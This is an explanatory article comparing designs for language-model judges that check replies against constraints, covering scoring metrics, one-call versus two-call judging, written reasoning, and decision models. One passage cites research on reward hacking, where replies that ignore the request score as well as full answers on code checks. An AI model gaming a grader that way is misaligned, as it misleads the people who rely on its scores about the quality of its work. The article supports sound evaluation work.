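# Checking model outputs against constraints with a language-model judge: one call or two

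## What a constraint judge does and how it is scored

People who deploy a language model usually want its output to follow certain rules. A *constraint* is one such rule that a reader can check on its own, such as a length limit, a required fact or a prohibited kind of content. Increasingly, the checking is done by another language model, called a *judge*. The label it returns for a constraint, such as met, partly met or not met, is its *verdict*. A judge can reason about the output and give its verdict in a single request, or it can reason in one request and give the verdict in another. Which arrangement works better is an open question.

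An invented case will help. A shop uses a model to answer its customers. Every reply must have at most 60 words, mention the 14-day return period and give no legal advice. A customer writes that her new kettle arrived cracked, and the model answers:

> I'm sorry your kettle arrived cracked. If you send it back with the prepaid label from the parcel, we will refund the full price. Consumer law entitles you to your money back because the kettle was faulty on arrival.

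The reply has 44 words, well under the limit. It doesn't mention 14 days or any other return period, so it clearly fails that constraint. Whether it gives legal advice is harder to judge. The last sentence tells the customer what the law entitles her to, and a cautious company lawyer might well call that advice. A colleague could answer that the sentence only gives a reason for a refund the shop has already offered, and doesn't recommend any legal step.

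### What code can check and what it cannot

A few lines of code can check the word limit and return the same answer every time, so it needs no judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, list 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, including word and sentence counts, required and forbidden keywords, and a ban on commas. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, use code to check length, format and keyword constraints, which they call "hard", and a model to check everything else, such as style, which they call "soft".

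Checks written in code can also misjudge a reply. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that had to end with the words "P.S. I do like the cake". A model that puts the sentence in bold has arguably obeyed, but a plain string comparison fails it because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. The researchers therefore added a looser check, which strips formatting and drops the first or last line before trying again. This check can wrongly pass a reply that exceeds a word limit, because dropping the first line shortens it.

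Searching a reply for "14-day" is not a reliable way to check that it states the return period. The search would fail a reply that gives the customer "two weeks to send it back" and pass one that warns of a 14-day wait for delivery. Legal advice has no keyword to search for. *IFBench*, a benchmark made up entirely of constraints checked by code, has the same limit. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the paper that introduced it, acknowledges that many constraints set by real users have no easily verified ground truth.

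Evaluators used to handle such cases with either human readers or automatic metrics. People read with care, but they are slow and expensive and do not always agree. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by the words it shares with a reference text. Word overlap often misses the finer points (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*), and the shop has no reference reply to compare with. A model judge costs far less than a person. It can also apply whatever criterion the task calls for and explain its result in words. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) lists these two abilities near the top of its advantages.

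Constraint judges are used most visibly in benchmarks, the fixed sets of test prompts on which developers compare models. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scores some constraints with ordinary functions and uses a model for the semantic and the business or legal ones. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, a judge rules after each turn on every constraint still in force. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), physicians break the expected answer into separate criteria, and an automated grader decides on each.

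Developers also test for broken constraints before a release. Anthropic's September 2026 release document for the model Mythos 5.1 compares how readily successive models ignore explicit constraints. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Meta, points out that the failure rates behind release decisions are only as good as the judge that produced them. Verdicts can also serve as a reward, the number that training pushes a model to raise.

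A verdict on a constraint shows only whether the response meets that constraint. The one-word reply "Sorry." meets a 60-word limit and a ban on legal advice, but it doesn't help the customer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, criticize code checks because a response that ignores the request altogether can score as well as one that answers it in full. A model judge has the same problem if its prompt asks only about the constraint, so checking whether the customer got help requires a separate question.

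### What goes into a judgement and what comes out

A *call* is one request to a model, with its own prompt and its own reply. The *context* of a call is everything the model reads in it. For the kettle reply that would be the instructions to the judge, the customer's message, the constraint and the reply itself. Gu and colleagues write the whole procedure as

E ← P(x ⊕ C)

where x is the text under judgement, C is what surrounds it (they keep the word "context" for this part alone), P is the model and E is the evaluation that the model generates. The sign in the middle stands for the way the designer combines the two, since the judged text can sit at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the prompt.

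*Written reasoning* is text in which the model works toward its verdict before stating it. A model generates each part of its reply based on the text before it, so reasoning can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Li and colleagues therefore treat the result and the explanation as separate outputs of a judge. A fluent explanation written after a verdict is not evidence that the judge used that reasoning to reach it.

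How many constraints a judge checks per call is a separate choice from whether it reasons and rules in the same call. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, a benchmark that tests judges on individual constraints, give the judge the full list and collect one label for each item. The judge in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* sees one constraint at a time and returns a score from 1 to 10. To save computing, Peng and colleagues ask for a single yes or no on all the soft constraints together. The two choices together determine the total number of calls. Judging the kettle reply on three constraints one by one, with separate calls for reasoning and ruling, takes six calls.

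Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with *gold labels*, the verdicts that human annotators settled on. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, annotators labelled every constraint yes, partial or no, and three of them independently labelled a shared tenth of the instances to measure how far they agreed. Zhao and colleagues take the majority vote of three physicians. *SEQUOR* instead told each of two models to write one answer that satisfies a constraint and another that violates it, used the instruction as the label, and inspected a sample by hand. This takes little annotation work and probably yields clear cases, since a model told to violate the rule on legal advice is unlikely to write anything as debatable as the sentence about consumer law.

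### Judging one output and choosing between two

Constraint checking is a form of *pointwise* judging, in which the judge measures one output against a criterion. In *pairwise* judging, the judge reads two outputs and picks the better one. Much of the research on judges uses pairs, partly because people find it easier to say which of two texts they prefer than to score either one.

The two tasks can call for different verdicts on the same replies. Suppose a second reply to the kettle customer is warmer and better organised but also leaves out the return period. A pairwise judge can correctly choose it, while a pointwise judge has to fail both replies for that omission. It is also unsafe to infer one kind of verdict from the other. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give output A a 5 and output B a 4, yet not choose A when comparing them side by side.

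Scores from the two settings also mean different things. Every pair in a pairwise test has a winner and a loser, so the labels are balanced, and a judge that picks blindly gets about half of them right when the order is shuffled. Collot and colleagues accept plain accuracy for that case. Labels in constraint checking are unbalanced because models satisfy most of the constraints they receive. A five-point improvement on preference pairs therefore does not directly predict how many more missed return periods a judge would catch.

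### Scoring the judge

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Of the 653 constraints in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the annotators marked 555 (85%) as met, 65 (10%) as not met and 33 (5%) as partly met. A judge that always answers "met" would therefore be 85% accurate but miss every failure, which is what it is meant to find.

*Macro-F1* exposes this judge. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the constraints with that gold label that the judge found. F1 combines them:

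F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge that always answers "met" has a precision of 85/100 and a recall of 1 on that label, so its F1 there is 1.70/1.85, or about 0.92. Its F1 is 0 for both "not met" and "partly met" because it never gives those labels. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three F1 scores, so the five partly met constraints count as much as the 85 met ones. For this judge it is (0.92 + 0 + 0)/3, or about 0.31.

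Compare a judge that does read the replies and makes mistakes of every kind (the numbers are invented):

| Gold label | Judge: met | Judge: partly met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met (85) | 72 | 8 | 5 |
| Partly met (5) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Not met (10) | 1 | 1 | 8 |

This judge is right 82 times, three fewer than the judge that reads nothing. Its F1 is 0.90 for "met", 0.25 for "partly met" and 0.67 for "not met", and its macro-F1 is 0.61.

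*Cohen's kappa* takes another route to the same problem. It asks how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each label appears in the judge's output and in the gold labels. The judge that always answers "met" agrees with the gold labels in 85% of cases, the same rate expected by chance, so its kappa is exactly 0. For the judge in the table, chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.10 × 0.14, or about 0.66, and kappa is 0.48.

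Plain kappa counts all mistakes equally. But when the gold label is "not met", answering "met" is surely worse than answering "partly met", and on a scale from 1 to 10, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is hardly a disagreement. *Weighted kappa* therefore weights each mistake by its distance on the scale, or by the square of that distance. With unsquared distances, the kappa for the judge in the table rises to 0.55, because most of its mistakes are only one step off.

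Collot and colleagues object to both macro-F1 and kappa because both change with the mix of labels in the test set, even when the judge stays the same. For the judge in the table, F1 for "partly met" would double from 0.25 to 0.50 if the set held equal numbers of each label and the judge made each kind of error at the same rate, because there would be fewer met constraints to mislabel as partly met. Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average recall over the labels, which does not depend on the mix.

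| Measure | Always "met" | Judge in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.48 |
| Weighted kappa (simple distances) | 0 | 0.55 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.33 | 0.68 |

Their argument starts from how developers use a judge, which is mostly to compare models. If x is the true share of outputs that break a constraint, the judge reports a share of TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x), where TPR is the rate at which it flags real failures and FPR is the rate at which it flags outputs that are fine. The reported difference between two models is therefore the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. The judge in the table answers "not met" for 8 of the 10 failures and for 6 of the other 90 constraints, so the factor is about 0.73, and a true gap of ten points would appear as about seven. Under the always-"met" judge, the factor is zero and every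 model appears to meet every constraint.

They also argue that kappa measures the wrong thing, since it was made for comparing two fallible raters and a gold label is supposed to be the truth. That argument works for word counts. But the gold label for legal advice is itself decided by a vote, so it helps to know how well a person would have done against it. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy, macro-F1 and kappa, and similarly test each of their physicians against a reference drawn from the other two. Comparing the judge with human performance in this way seems more informative for constraints that need interpretation.

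None of these measures shows whether a judge would give the same verdict if asked again. Models usually generate text with some randomness, and a setting called temperature controls how much. To measure *consistency*, Lee and colleagues put the same question to the same judge five times at a temperature of 1.0 and calculate the share of constraints on which the five verdicts are not all identical. If the judge finds no legal advice in the kettle reply four times but finds some once, the constraint counts as inconsistent, even though only four of the ten possible pairs of runs disagree. A companion measure counts the disagreeing pairs instead. Consistency doesn't show that a judge is correct, since the always-"met" judge is perfectly consistent.

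### Three designs and four disputes

Some designers have the judge give a verdict without writing any reasoning. Others ask for the reasoning and then the verdict in one call. A third group uses two calls, one to analyse the output and another to read the analysis and give the verdict.

They differ on four questions. The first is whether the second call catches enough mistakes to justify the extra time and money. The second is what a judge should do with a constraint like "no legal advice", which careful readers can interpret differently. The third is whether a judge with room to reason will start *solving* the task, drafting its own ideal answer to the kettle customer and marking the shop's reply down wherever it differs. The fourth concerns *framing*, meaning anything in the judge's context, other than the task, the constraint and the output, that can change the verdict, such as a remark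 that the reply comes from the shop's most experienced agent.

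## Judging in a single call, with and without written reasoning

A judge that works in a single call doesn't have to pass information to a second call. When it decides whether the kettle reply gives legal advice, its context still includes the sentence about consumer law and any reasoning it has just written about that sentence.

The best argument for one call is that the judge has the original texts available when it reaches a verdict. With two calls, the designer has to choose what the second one reads. Suppose the first call correctly notes that the reply apologises, explains how to send the kettle back and promises a full refund. If the second call reads only these notes, it can't determine whether the reply mentioned a return period. Passing on the original texts as well avoids the problem, but the designer then has to pay for the second call to read them again.

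Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, write the cost of judging N texts as

cost = N × (α × B_in + β × B)

where B_in is the length of the prompt and B the length allowed for the reply, both in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and α and β are the prices of an input token and an output token. Say the prompt has 400 tokens, the reasoning 300 and the verdict 5, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. These numbers are invented. With the price of an input token as the unit, one verdict costs:

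| Design | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 400 | 5 | 425 |
| Reasoning and verdict in one call | 400 | 305 | 1,925 |
| Reasoning call, then ruling call | 400 + 700 | 300 + 5 | 2,625 |

The ruling call adds about 36% to the cost and some delay, because it can't start until the reasoning call has finished. A verdict with written reasoning costs four and a half times as much as a bare label. A developer who has settled on one call must still decide whether the judge should reason at all, and that choice affects the cost more than the number of calls does.

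### The case for reasoning first

To rule that the kettle reply gives no return period, a judge has to check that none of the reply's three sentences states one. If it can write before ruling, it can note what each sentence contains. Otherwise, it must do the whole check in the computation that produces a single word.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested how much this matters with three small open models from the Qwen 3 family, which can run with or without a "thinking" mode that writes out reasoning before the answer. The judges had to pick the better of two replies in RewardBench, a benchmark in which people have marked one reply in each pair as preferred. Every pair appeared in both orders. The researchers also tried cheaper kinds of help for the non-thinking judge, including seven worked examples in the prompt and a rubric, meaning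 a written description of what a good reply must do. For the largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, accuracy in percent was:

| Setting | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8 |

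Thinking raised the average by 10.5 points and used less than twice the computation. When the two replies swapped places, the judge also picked the same winner in 91% of cases, up from 83% without thinking.

Of the columns, safety most resembles constraint checking. There the rubric beat thinking by almost eight points, and by almost thirteen for the 1.7-billion model. The rubric made the smallest model worse, but that model was close to guessing on safety anyway. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the rubric's advantage to the task, since safety judging applies a policy and their rubric spelled out what a correct refusal contains and which failures count against it. A constraint judge always has its criterion in the prompt, so it may already have part of the benefit that thinking brought in the other columns. The comparison tested thinking and the rubric separately, so it doesn't show how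 much thinking would add for a judge that already has a rubric.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the opposite experiment by removing the reasoning. Their judges normally wrote a detailed explanation before choosing between two answers, but in a follow-up they were prompted to output only the decision. The test has 650 questions with six answers each and no gold labels. It measures how often a judge contradicts itself when two answers swap places, and how many of its choices would have to change to form a coherent ranking. The six answers come from models of very different ability in the easy version and from the same model in the hard version.

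Without explanations, most judges contradicted themselves more often in both versions, but the effect on the hard version varied by judge. Qwen3-30B, a weaker model, became 52% less stable, while DeepSeek-V3 and other strong models stayed about as stable or improved slightly. Self-contradiction is only indirect evidence about correctness, but the two seem closely linked. Across thirteen judges, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between this kind of instability and the error rate on labelled pairs.

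### Reasoning off and on in constraint checking

Both of those studies are about choosing between two texts, but the benchmark by Lee and colleagues tests constraint checking. It takes 141 instructions, with 653 constraints in total, from two older benchmarks, InFoBench and ComplexBench. One instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and the response to be judged is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The gold labels are yes for having two sentences, no for avoiding the letter and yes for correct grammar.

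The researchers used responses from a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, because a stronger one would have met nearly every constraint and left few failures to detect. Even so, only 8% of the constraints in the easiest part of the benchmark are not fully met, compared with 24% in the most complex part, where instructions average 228 words. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.88.

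Each judge had instructions to rule on every constraint independently and not to reward fluent writing when a constraint is broken. Four commercial models ran with their built-in reasoning off and then on. The last column gives the share of constraints on which five repeated runs disagreed.

| Judge | Reasoning | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 0.775 | 0.592 | 9.49% |
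| GPT-5.2 | on | 0.809 | 0.616 | 14.70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 0.822 | 0.585 | 2.94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | on | 0.848 | 0.603 | 14.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 0.821 | 0.607 | 5.72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | on | 0.828 | 0.637 | 5.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | off | 0.855 | 0.518 | 7.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | on | 0.836 | 0.569 | 14.77% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because 85% of the gold labels are yes. A judge that always answers yes would be more accurate than eight of the eleven runs in the benchmark, including seven of the eight above. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost two points of accuracy but gained five of macro-F1, presumably because it found more of the broken constraints but wrongly faulted some that the response had met.

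Macro-F1 rose for all four judges with written reasoning, which is the most direct evidence available that reasoning helps a constraint judge. The gains are small, from 0.018 to 0.051. Only 33 constraints have the gold label partial, which is the hardest label for these judges and makes up a third of the score. Getting three or four more of those right can raise a judge's macro-F1 by 0.02. The exact size of any one gain therefore means little, though the consistent direction across all four judges is still some evidence that reasoning helps.

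The stability results are much less favourable to reasoning. Five runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 19 constraints without reasoning and on 92 with it. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also became less stable, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved, by half a point. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes how a judge settles borderline constraints. A likely mechanism is that a reasoning judge samples every word leading up to the label, while a judge without reasoning samples only the label. One run may begin by noting that the shop cites consumer law, and another by noting that the customer has already been offered a refund, and the two can then reach opposite verdicts on the same reply.

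The accuracy and macro-F1 columns don't show this instability because they come from runs at temperature 0, where the judge always takes its most likely next token. A developer who runs a reasoning judge once at an ordinary temperature gets one of several possible verdicts and can't tell whether another run would have given a different one. Voting over repeated calls can reduce this variation, but the extra calls mean the judge is no longer cheap to run.

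### Ruling at once and reading the probabilities

When a judge gives its label immediately, a developer who can see its token probabilities has the advantage of knowing how likely each label was, as well as which one the judge returned. These probabilities exist because a model computes one for every possible next token before it writes a token.

Take two replies to the kettle customer and the rule against legal advice. One is the original reply, with its sentence about consumer law. The other leaves that sentence out. Code "met" as 1, "partly met" as 0.5 and "not met" as 0, and suppose the judge gives these probabilities:

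| Reply | Met | Partly met | Not met | Top label | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sentence on consumer law | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | met | 0.525 |
| Without it | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | met | 0.935 |

The mean is the sum of each label's value multiplied by its probability. Both replies pass on the top label alone, but the means show that the judge was nearly split on the original reply. A developer could therefore send any reply with a mean below, say, 0.7 to a person.

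Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking the mean of a judge's probability distribution over labels with taking its top label. They tested GPT-4o and three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all now several generations old, on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, another set of reply pairs with human preferences. The judges either scored replies from 1 to 9, separately or side by side, or named the better one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

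The researchers also ran every judge with and without a short explanation before the judgement. When the judges gave scores and the researchers took the mean, the version without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 cases. When the judges named the better reply, reasoning usually helped, and it raised one small model's accuracy on MT-Bench from 33% to 75%. So the result doesn't contradict that of Jayarao and colleagues, whose judges also had to name the better reply.

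Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to what they call sharpening. Before the judge writes any reasoning, it may give some probability to the scores that fit each of two readings of a reply. Once it has written an argument for one reading, nearly all the probability moves to the score that argument supports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single replies on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it.

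In symbols, a judge that rules at once gives P(v | x), the probability of verdict v for the material x. A judge that reasons gives P(v | x, r), where r is the one argument it happened to write. To learn how divided the reasoning judge really is, one would have to average over the arguments it could have written:

P(v) = Σ P(r | x) × P(v | x, r)

In practice, that means running the judge many times. This may also be why Claude Haiku 4.5 became so unstable with reasoning on. The uncertainty that shows up in a direct judge's probabilities on a single run would instead show up as disagreement between runs that are each confident.

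How much of this carries over to constraints is less clear than "30 of 40" suggests, because most of the mean's advantage in these tests comes from breaking ties. If a judge gives both replies a 7, the tie earns half a point, but the means are almost never equal. When GPT-4o scored single replies on RewardBench without reasoning, the top labels tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right reply in 72% of those. This accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 points, of the 4.0-point gap between the two methods. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

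A constraint judge assesses one reply at a time, so two replies cannot tie. If the developer only wants a label, the relevant comparison is between the judge's top labels with and without reasoning. For single replies on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised top-label accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 6.5 points for the mean. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the test, dropping it lowered top-label accuracy by about one point. These results are weak evidence against reasoning when the developer only needs a label, but stronger evidence against it when the developer wants to set a threshold or find the doubtful cases.

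Converting the mean back into a verdict can also produce a label the judge rated unlikely. In the table above, the mean of 0.525 is closest to "partly met", but the judge gave that label the lowest probability of the three and split most of the probability between "met" and "not met". On a scale from 1 to 9, the midpoint between two ratings is usually a sensible compromise. For constraints, it seems safer to use the mean as a measure of doubt and take the verdict from the top label or a person.

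### Ten tokens against thousands

A short verdict may be good enough even without access to probabilities. Laddha and colleagues gave 16 small open judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a question, the correct answer and a model's attempt, and asked whether the attempt was correct. They tested one setting with a limit of 10 tokens, enough for a word, and another with a limit of 8,192 tokens and instructions to reason step by step. Each setting produced 64,824 judgements per judge. Three of the models always reason, so they could only run with the higher limit.

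Of the 13 that ran both ways, six did better with 10 tokens and seven with 8,192. Here are some of them:

| Judge | Parameters | 10 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

The best result in the comparison came from a 10-token verdict. Judge size seems to matter, since short verdicts worked better for four of the five judges with at least 7 billion parameters but for only two of the eight smaller ones. The subject also matters. Most judges did better with short verdicts on mathematics and with long ones on common-sense questions.

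These judges were given the right answer, and the short prompt told them to look only at the attempt's final answer. Checking a constraint like "Mention the 14-day return period" is similar because the judge has a specific fact to look for, so ten tokens are probably enough. But a constraint like "Give no legal advice" offers nothing to match against, so we can't assume that short verdicts would work as well for it.

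### Models built to decide without writing

In September 2026 TypeSafe released Jev, a model that can't write explanations. It takes a text and a set of questions and returns a probability for each permitted answer. Other developers soon published models that work the same way, and the class is now known as *decision models*. A decision model used as a constraint judge always rules without first reasoning in writing.

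Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 of them with four ordinary language models on eleven benchmarks. Two of these bear on whether a judge needs to reason. In LLMBar, the judge picks the reply that follows an instruction better. In JudgeBench, it picks the one that is correct, which often means working through a hard problem. Accuracy in percent was:

| Judge | LLMBar | JudgeBench |
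|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 87.4 | 82.3 |
| DReX-Max (decision model) | 88.3 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 87.8 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 89.6 | 93.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 91.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, no reasoning | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning | 84.7 | 84.0 |

Written reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by almost nine points on correctness but by less than two on instruction following, which is closer to constraint checking. It raised the small Qwen model's scores by about 17 points or more on both. Like the results of Feng and colleagues, this suggests that leaving out written reasoning makes a strong judge only slightly worse at judging instruction following, but makes a weak judge much worse. Reasoning is also slow. The small model took 117 seconds per judgement with it, while a decision model of the same size took 0.7 seconds on the same laptop.

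Decision models also give reliable probabilities for their verdicts. A judge is *calibrated* if, for example, the verdicts it gives with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual accuracy. Jev's was 0.019, while those of the four ordinary judges ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. Good calibration makes it practical to send only the doubtful cases to another model. When a decision model judged every LLMBar pair and passed the least certain 17% to Claude Opus 5.5, accuracy reached 91.7%, the same as using Opus for every pair.

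Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, come closer to constraint checking, because their judges rule on individual criteria of a single text. They gave 5,003 such judgements from seven human-labelled benchmarks to Jev, to a similar model from Perplexity called Decider and to three low-priced language models that reason before they answer. Two sets of criteria call for a plain verdict of met or unmet. One checks students' chemistry answers and the other checks chatbot replies to health questions:

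| Judge | Chemistry answers | Health replies |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0% | 77.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 76.4% |

Jev was significantly ahead of the language models in three of these six comparisons and significantly behind in none. Its significant losses were all in other comparisons, on criteria with a graded scale, such as essay quality rated on several levels. Judging everything cost six cents with Jev and between 29 and 325 times as much with the language models when they judged one criterion at a time.

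In this study, the language models repeated Jev's answer on 96% of its most confident errors, where independent mistakes would have produced about 50% agreement. If written reasoning corrected hasty verdicts, the models should often have been right in these cases. Raising the reasoning effort did not change this pattern. Some of the shared errors may be cases where the human label is doubtful, but they still suggest that many errors in judging criteria have little to do with how long the judge thinks.

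### One constraint at a time or the whole list

A judge can check the kettle reply against its three constraints in one call or in three. The usual argument for separate calls is the *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences every individual rating. A judge that has just failed the reply for its missing return period may be more likely to fault the sentence on consumer law. Rao and Callison-Burch make one criterion per call their default for this reason. But a judge that sees the full list can match each fault to the right rule. If one constraint asks for the return period and another for clear return instructions, it is less likely to penalise the same omission twice.

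There is little direct evidence comparing the two modes. Rao and Callison-Burch ran their language models on the same material both ways, with all criteria in one call and with a separate call for each. Their main conclusions held in both modes. The decision models still kept up in most comparisons, and the judges still made the same mistakes. Separate calls multiply the number of requests by the number of criteria but raise the cost far less, probably because output costs the most and a judge has to reason about each criterion in either mode.

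Lee and colleagues always gave the judge the whole list of constraints, so their results can't show whether splitting it would help. They do show that, for most models, repeated runs disagreed most on instructions with only two constraints and less as the list grew. The researchers tentatively suggest that a longer list breaks the task down more explicitly. But the long and short lists come from different instructions, and the constraints in the long lists may just be clearer.

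With a list, the judge has to return all its labels in one structured reply, so every verdict is lost if the program can't read that reply. When Lee and colleagues changed the layout or order of the prompt, Llama 3.2 3B changed 10.5% of its verdicts, or 27.6% if unreadable replies also count as changes. The two figures were almost the same for the commercial models, so this is mainly a problem for small judges.

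Asking for a single yes or no on all the constraints, as Peng and colleagues do in *VerIF*, takes even less compute, but the shop wouldn't know what to fix after a "no" on the kettle reply. A single question may also be harder for a weak judge. Subramanian found that replacing one overall question with a checklist of small ones raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models on LLMBar by 8 to 17 points but didn't improve the strongest model's. With decision models, the choice between one call and many mostly doesn't arise, because they answer a list of questions in one request and return a separate probability for each.

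For a strong judge, checking the whole list of constraints in one call looks like a reasonable default. Separate calls make more sense for a small judge, or for a constraint important enough that the shop doesn't want the other constraints to affect the verdict on it.

### Checking the reasoning without another call

When a judge gives its reasoning and verdict in one reply, the verdict can contradict the reasoning. For example, the judge may write that the output never states a return period and then answer "met". People rarely read thousands of explanations to catch such contradictions, which is one reason designers add a second call for the verdict.

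Ordinary code can catch some of these cases if the judge has to reason in a fixed form. For the return period, the prompt could ask the judge to quote the passage that states it, then give the number of days stated there, and then give the verdict. A program can check that the passage occurs in the reply and that the number is 14. If the passage is empty but the verdict is "met", the program can flag the contradiction or overrule the verdict without another model call.

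For the rule on legal advice, the judge could quote the sentence that comes closest to advice and state whether it recommends a legal step. Code can confirm that the quotation appears in the output and that the verdict follows from the stated answer. It cannot check whether the sentence about consumer law actually recommends a legal step, so if the judge misreads that sentence and gives a matching verdict, its reply passes every check.

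## Reasoning in one call and ruling in a second

Two-call judging adds a second model call, which might catch misreadings that code can't. First, a *reasoning call* writes an analysis of the kettle reply. Then a *ruling call* reads the analysis, with or without the reply itself, and returns the verdict.

### The case for the split

The best reason to split the work is that a judge can detect a problem and still give a verdict that ignores it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, found this in fact-checking, where the judge reads a claim and some evidence and may answer that the evidence conflicts. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence as the gold label, four recent models declared the claim supported or refuted in 21% to 48% of cases. Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh context, only whether the evidence was materially two-sided. The two judges that met validity conditions set in advance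 answered yes on about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong, and on fewer than 12% of the claims where a one-sided verdict was correct. So these two judges could usually detect the conflict when they were not also asked for a verdict.

A constraint judge whose verdict contradicts its own reasoning may have been swayed by something else, perhaps the reply's overall helpfulness. A second call that asks only for a ruling on one narrow question gives the judge less to be distracted by. But when Xu had judges break their decision into parts, a substantial share of the errors remained, and some of the improvement came from judges calling one-sided evidence conflicting. A judge asked only to look for faults may likewise find some that aren't there.

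Another argument for the split is that the reasoning call can write in any form, because nobody has to extract a label from its reply. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared the pairwise verdicts a judge gave after writing freely with forced verdicts, which they read from the first token it was about to write. Three Qwen3 judges did not naturally open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On those pairs, the forced verdict changed 90% of the time when the two replies swapped places, compared with 48% after free writing, so it mostly depended on which reply came first. However, accuracy hardly differed between the two methods, and a single call that reasons first and gives its label at the end also avoids the problem. The result is a good reason not to demand the verdict at the start, but only a weak reason to add a second call.

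Splitting the calls also lets a person or a program read the analysis before the ruling call and correct it if it misses something. If the shop's lawyer later decides that replies may cite the law as a reason for a refund, the developer can reuse the stored analyses and rerun only the ruling calls.

Code can do part of this inspection after a single call, for instance by checking quotations. *VERDI* (2026) also scores how well the reasoning fits the verdict, using the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the verdict. If a judge reaches four intermediate conclusions and three support its verdict, the score is 0.75. However, a single call gives no chance to intervene between the analysis and the verdict.

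### From extracting an answer to checking it

The two-prompt arrangement began as a way to get answers in a usable format. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) used one prompt to elicit step-by-step reasoning without worked examples, then a second, containing the first prompt and the reasoning, to get the final answer in the right form. Kojima and colleagues note that prompts with worked examples don't need the second step, because the examples already show the model how an answer should end.

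Later that year, *Large Language Models are Pretty Good Zero-Shot Video Game Bug Detectors* (2022) used the same scheme for multiple-choice questions about events in games. The first prompt could also suggest a point of view, such as that of a game designer or a player. The second prompt repeated everything so far and ended with "Among (a) through (d), the answer is", so that the model, rather than a text-processing program, would extract the answer from its reasoning.

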